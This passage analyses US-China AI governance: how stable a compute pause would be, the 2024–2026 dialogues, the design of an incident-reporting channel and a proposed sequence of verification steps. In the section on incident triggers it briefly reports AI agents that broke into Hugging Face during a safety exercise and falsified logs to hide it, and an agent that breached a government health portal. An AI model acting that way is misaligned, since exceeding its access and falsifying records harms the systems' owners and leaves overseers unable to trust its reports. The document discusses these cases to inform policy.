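Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade, while the follower in Gan's example needs a year or less. The estimates differ partly because they describe different kinds of cheating. The secret project in Plan A has only the 1.5% of existing chips that inspectors missed, and new chips go to audited sites. Gan's follower runs its normal research programme, and its computing power keeps growing.

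Gan's calculation therefore applies best if a state can secretly use the chips it has declared. If inspectors can prevent this, growth in declared computing power helps a secret project much less. The state could still expel the inspectors and use all its chips openly, but its rival would know at once and have the whole response window to act.

Gan's pause also starts at a different stage, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses when AI reaches the level of top human experts. At that level, Gan assumes that research is ten times as fast with the same computing power. His dates show how demanding a five-year pause would be, although these differences mean they are not forecasts for Plan A. Extending his equation to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of a little over a month, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes.

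Plan A's open research could shorten the window further. If it brings the two countries level, neither has to catch up before pulling ahead. Gan calculates that a pause between equals can't hold at all if a six-month lead is decisive, but can hold until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead.

### Review dates, chip limits and shared safety research

Gan's result is a reason for states to start with small agreements, even if these do nothing to build trust. A chip register or a trial inspection could make later monitoring cheaper, and halving that cost adds almost 13 months to the pause. Ideally, states would do this work before the pause, because the window starts shrinking as soon as the pause begins.

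The inspection rules would also have to become stricter over time. A one-year deadline for detecting any breakout might be enough at first. But a follower that broke out at month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who discovered it after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late. Regular reviews would let the parties shorten the deadline as computing power grows.

Alternatively, the parties could limit the growth of computing power, much as the Iran agreement limited centrifuges. If research capacity stopped growing, a pause would not get easier to break over time. But this would conflict with Plan A, which needs vast computing power during the pause to run AI systems that work on safety and the economy. The plan also gives every citizen a payment tied to the supply of computing power. That payment rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so a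 government would find it hard to stop the supply from growing.

Shared safety research would cost less. Gan estimates that requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Restraint would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, and the pause could hold until month 25.5. Checking the research would raise the cost of monitoring, but the pause would still last longer than it would without the requirement unless that cost rose by more than 27%.

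The parties could also agree to a shorter pause. With Gan's original numbers, a 24-month pause would hold throughout, because from about month 17 the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. Renewing it would be harder because, if neither country's AI had advanced, the second pause would begin with a window of only 5.74 months, and both countries would sign only if monitoring cost at least 17% less than in the first.

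## What have the United States and China agreed, and what could come next?

No published agreement between the United States and China limits the computing power either country may use or the capabilities of its AI systems. Since May 2024, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders have also affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the American side, that people should take part in other major military decisions.

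### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society criticizes both delegations because neither came from an institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

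In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The safety organisation Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with this statement in its newsletter, AI Safety in China (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). That would make it a small success for sequencing, since an exchange of information would have led to a commitment on conduct within six months. But MacCarthy and Schonander believe each government already wanted to keep people in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the statement made existing policies public without changing them.

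The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On May 19, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The official Chinese text describes an agreement to talk rather than a signed safety pact. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but the Asia Society noted that Washington had not issued a parallel statement.

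Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that his team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team discussed AI during trade talks in New York on September 20, eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same commitments. It calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and schedules the next exchange "by November",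 according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The White House also reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected "the US side's wording". The dispute is minor, but later agreements would depend on shared definitions of much harder terms, such as "training run" or "dangerous capability".

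Two other items concern military risk. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to the American list, Trump argued for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. This item does not appear on the Chinese list.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later in the interview he spoke only of launching major military operations, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

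These versions would permit different things. If a commander launches an air defence operation and an AI system then chooses which aircraft to shoot down without asking anyone, that would break the first version but might satisfy the last, because a person launched the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who has five seconds to reject a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it.

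The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because it mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them. Bessent presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make a shared principle sound like a firmer commitment than it was.

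It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In their later accounts, Bessent and Xinhua did not report a separate session, an exchange on testing or a working incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

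Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting this year. They will probably focus on trade. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a truce they extended by two months from November 10.

| Date | Step | Kind | Published basis | Provision for verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
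| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Information | Separate statements | None |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Conduct | White House account of the leaders' meeting | None |
| May 2026 | Decision to hold a dialogue | Information | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement | None |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Information | Separate American and Chinese lists | None |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Conduct | Bessent's remarks | None |

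None of the five steps limits a quantity. The incident channel is easier to check than the two conduct commitments, because the victim of an AI accident may discover it even if no warning comes from abroad.

### Which incidents should trigger a warning?

The September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

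VOA asked several experts how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

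Two incidents from 2026 show how much the choice of trigger matters. In the first, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In the second, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover the first incident, since Hugging Face is based in New York, but probably not the second. Chan's might cover neither if the damage was small. Yet the Chinese government would surely want to know that an American company's agent had entered another government's systems.

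A lower reporting threshold catches more of the dangerous incidents but produces more notices. Suppose one country has 1,000 AI security incidents a year, and five of them could endanger the other country. A low threshold might produce 200 notices that include all five, or one in 40, while a high threshold might produce ten notices but miss two of the five. The governments could avoid this choice by sending a monthly summary of lesser incidents and reserving urgent calls for the worst.

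Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A state that warned its rival of an accident would want to be believed. Suppose an American AI agent disrupts Chinese hospitals, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of accidents but would pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. A warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%, and silence would lower it to 12.5%.

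Silence is such strong evidence of an attack only if Washington knows what its companies' systems are doing. If companies tell the government about only half of their accidents in time, Washington can report only 45% of all accidents, and the probability of an accident should still be 44% after silence. Chinese officials who overestimated how well American companies report accidents could therefore mistake an ordinary delay for strong evidence of an attack.

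### Who reports, and who answers?

Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires this of the largest models' developers, but the reports would also have to reach the federal officials who run the channel. Before the September talks, Washington proposed a looser approach, asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A company that has just caused an incident has reasons to delay reporting it, including lawsuits and embarrassment.

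Open-weight models make reporting harder. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented servers to carry out an attack, the model's developer may never learn of it. A duty to report would have to cover the companies that rent out the servers, and some of them would be outside the United States and China.

The channel also needs staff who understand the technology and can get a company or ministry to act. The Asia Society calls the lack of such people an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it has had little political protection. The White House removed its new head four days after he took the job in April 2026. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it conducts offensive cyber operations, so Chinese officials would hesitate to send it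 details of their own vulnerabilities.

China has a similar problem. Its AI safety association, CnAISDA, is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. The Foreign Ministry can talk to Washington but cannot direct the internet regulator, the police or the armed forces. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, might be a better technical contact because it helped write China's framework for AI risks and already works with the internet regulator.

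Technical staff could exchange logs and help block a runaway agent, but they could not decide whether to treat an incident as an attack. Sisson therefore wants information to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The channel would need a technical desk for most incidents and a tested route from that desk to the leaders.

Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A short first notice could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent was still active, how to block it and whom to call, without revealing the model's weights or how the developer trained it. The hardest case is an agent that exploits a software flaw nobody has fixed. Describing the flaw would help the other country protect itself, but would also help its hackers. The sender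 could instead provide the network addresses to block, although that would give less protection against a second agent using the same flaw.

Calls on the channel might also go unanswered. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the US Defense Secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon incident. The two countries had set up a telephone link for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan.

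Regular use might reduce this risk. Staff who exchange a summary every month would have less reason to treat each call as a political concession. The annual meetings under the Incidents at Sea agreement are a model for reviewing complaints quietly. But regular contact cannot force a leader to answer. The governments could agree to continue technical exchanges when political talks stop, though China has suspended even climate talks because of a dispute over Taiwan.

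### How ambitious should the dialogue be?

MacCarthy and Schonander want a continuing exchange between technical experts, not a negotiation. Each government would share how it tests for and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither would make its precautions depend on a concession from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls, limits on Chinese open models, and Chinese access to American models, because any of these could dominate the talks.

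This approach avoids most of the disputes that have ended earlier talks, but it leaves out some of the most important dangers. For example, the experts could discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but not whether a model is too dangerous to publish. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue eventually, after the two sides have built some confidence.

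They wrote in July that Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the governments agreed to the incident channel, though without red lines. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had wanted agreements that placed some constraints on both countries. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow.

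R Street, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, accepts talks but advises against signing anything. As warnings, its *AI Dialogue with China* cites Japan, which left the naval treaties in the 1930s after its rivals had designed their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built biological weapons after signing a ban. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that outsiders could not tell whether a research programme was complying.

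The warning is stronger for agreements on algorithms, because research on them is much harder to monitor than chips or large training runs. Inspectors can count chips, and large training runs leave physical traces, although neither reveals exactly what a model can do. The biological weapons example is also less clear than R Street suggests. The United States had renounced these weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not cause that restraint, but it may have made the secret Soviet programme easier to overlook. R Street's advice would still allow the incident channel, since R Street praises the Cold War hotline and supports crisis management and voluntary norms.

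The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the two governments to discuss slowing AI development at the September talks. It proposed an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the presidents. At the summit, the governments agreed to create something like the red phone, and the dialogue partly meets the proposal for a working group. The published lists include neither the definition nor the research commitment, and the two governments issued their texts separately.

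The think tank argues that slowing down requires shared self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, might fear that a rogue AI from an American laboratory would cause chaos that threatened its rule. That fear would give Beijing a reason to ask how Washington controls its companies, but would not necessarily lead Beijing to slow its own companies.

Some AI developers also support coordination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for global cooperation in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside the laboratories and coordination across the industry. Those first steps do not need a treaty, but American companies that slowed down together would still face Chinese competitors. Anthropic has separately called for a "lawful, verifiable" mechanism for coordinated pacing, which would require many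 of the inspection methods that governments have not yet built.

### What does China want from the talks?

Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. These statements leave room for cooperation, but Kimmel warns the two governments may use the same words for different aims. A "controllable" system could be one that protects its users or one that does not depend on foreign technology.

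A post by the state broadcaster CCTV gave more specific conditions, which analysts widely read as Beijing's terms for the September talks. Washington would have to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that its rules bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. But CCTV also asked the United States to publish the rules, and the federal framework for reviewing frontier models remains secret.

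Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI collected in May mostly favoured limited cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges, exercises based on imagined incidents, and a way to communicate about real ones. She worried that one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed rules for assessing risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the rules would have to specify which uses are unacceptable.

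Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. She supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept safety rules that the United States set alone. She also wants developing countries to have a voice in AI governance. These experts do not speak for the Chinese government, but their proposals overlap considerably with MacCarthy and Schonander's. In both countries, the people who join these discussions may be more willing to cooperate than the officials who control chips or military secrets.

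### A poll of thirteen experts

Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. The former officials had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Both groups scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

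Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The group from the unofficial talks was more optimistic than the former officials about achieving it on nearly every topic, and considered the issues more urgent. The former officials gave only two topics a feasibility above 50%: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led the list:

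- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The poll is better evidence of a difference in outlook than of the exact order of the topics. Kimmel found the participants through his own professional contacts and their referrals. With only seven people in a group, changing one person's score by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. The former officials were also all American, so their answers show what experienced American negotiators expect, not what Beijing would accept.

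It is still unclear where to begin, because weapons and biosecurity led the poll while the incident channel would deal mostly with cyber accidents. The Asia Society considers cyber issues especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, since neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. A dialogue on those risks could therefore make progress even if the incident channel did not.

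Kimmel also describes a failed 2015 agreement on conduct, in which Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge depended on judging the other side's intent, and neither side trusted the other to do that. The understanding on human involvement in military action could fail for a similar reason, because it depends on what happens inside each country's command system.

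### Five steps and where they might stop

A possible sequence would begin with the incident channel and end with limits on training:

| Step | What it would teach the parties | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Whether the other side reports its own failures | Domestic reporting, a shared trigger, trained staff |
| Shared testing methods | Whether both sides recognise the same dangers | Matching technical bodies and tests that are safe to discuss |
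| Declared data centres | Where the other side's large computing sites are | Shared definitions and some way to find omissions |
| Notice of large training runs | When the other side may gain new capabilities | Rules for counting FLOP and a reliable record of chips |
| Caps on training | Whether the other side will give up a possible advantage | Strong verification, a shared view of the danger and few other holders |

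The two countries can start notifying each other of AI incidents without inspectors. If American victims discover ten incidents involving Chinese systems, and Beijing has reported six of them, Washington learns something about how reliable the channel is. It learns less about Chinese intentions, since even a government planning to cheat on a later agreement might report accidents. Poor domestic reporting could also explain why Beijing didn't report the other four, so the two sides would need regular reviews to find out what went wrong.

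Shared testing methods are the most natural second step. In 2025, China published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a separate framework for frontier models. American and Chinese experts could apply each framework to the same imagined incident and compare their judgements, without running a dangerous test or sharing a model.

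Going further would be difficult. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model, but officials in Washington can easily see such requests as attempts to obtain American technology. Amodei has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. In June 2026, American officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, which would leave its experts with less to share. The two countries could therefore agree on terms in the second step and still have no common test.

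Declaring data centres would reveal more about national power. The governments could begin with sites above 100 megawatts, many of which satellites can already find. Comparing the declarations with satellite images would show whether each side was honest about its largest sites. At the power use assumed in the earlier examples, however, the threshold would exempt any site with fewer than about 71,000 chips. A month-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about a seventh of that number. A threshold low enough to catch such a run would also cover many ordinary data centres, so it would require much closer inspection.

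The sequence would most likely stop at this third step. In the first two, governments would choose what information to share, while a useful register would let a rival look for omissions. The dispute over China's rented chips would make agreement harder. Kimmel thinks Beijing is reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control requires and prefers to catch up first, as it is doing with nuclear weapons. The United States also has reason to refuse, because its data centres may serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as ordinary customers.

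Negotiators could try to get around this obstacle by agreeing on notice of large training runs before the register. Each government would tell the other about runs that its companies had chosen to disclose, without naming the sites. This would be easier to accept, but neither side could tell whether the other's list was complete. American companies also keep their training schedules secret from one another and would worry about leaks. The notices could give useful warning of some new models, but they would be a poor basis for a cap.

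A cap would need a much larger political change. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A depend on both governments deciding that restraint is safer than competition. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China.

Even if each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success once the previous one was in place, the chance of completing all five would be only about 17%. The early steps will probably also take time, since the Asia Society expects the dialogue to need at least one to two years to produce a set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures. By then, more efficient training will probably have made any FLOP threshold chosen today too high. Negotiators could therefore achieve more in the early talks by agreeing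 on how to count training runs and revise a threshold than by choosing its final value.

A serious AI accident might persuade the governments to go beyond the second step, as the Cuban missile crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards a hotline and a test ban. It could also end the sequence of agreements much earlier if the country responsible did not answer the other's call.
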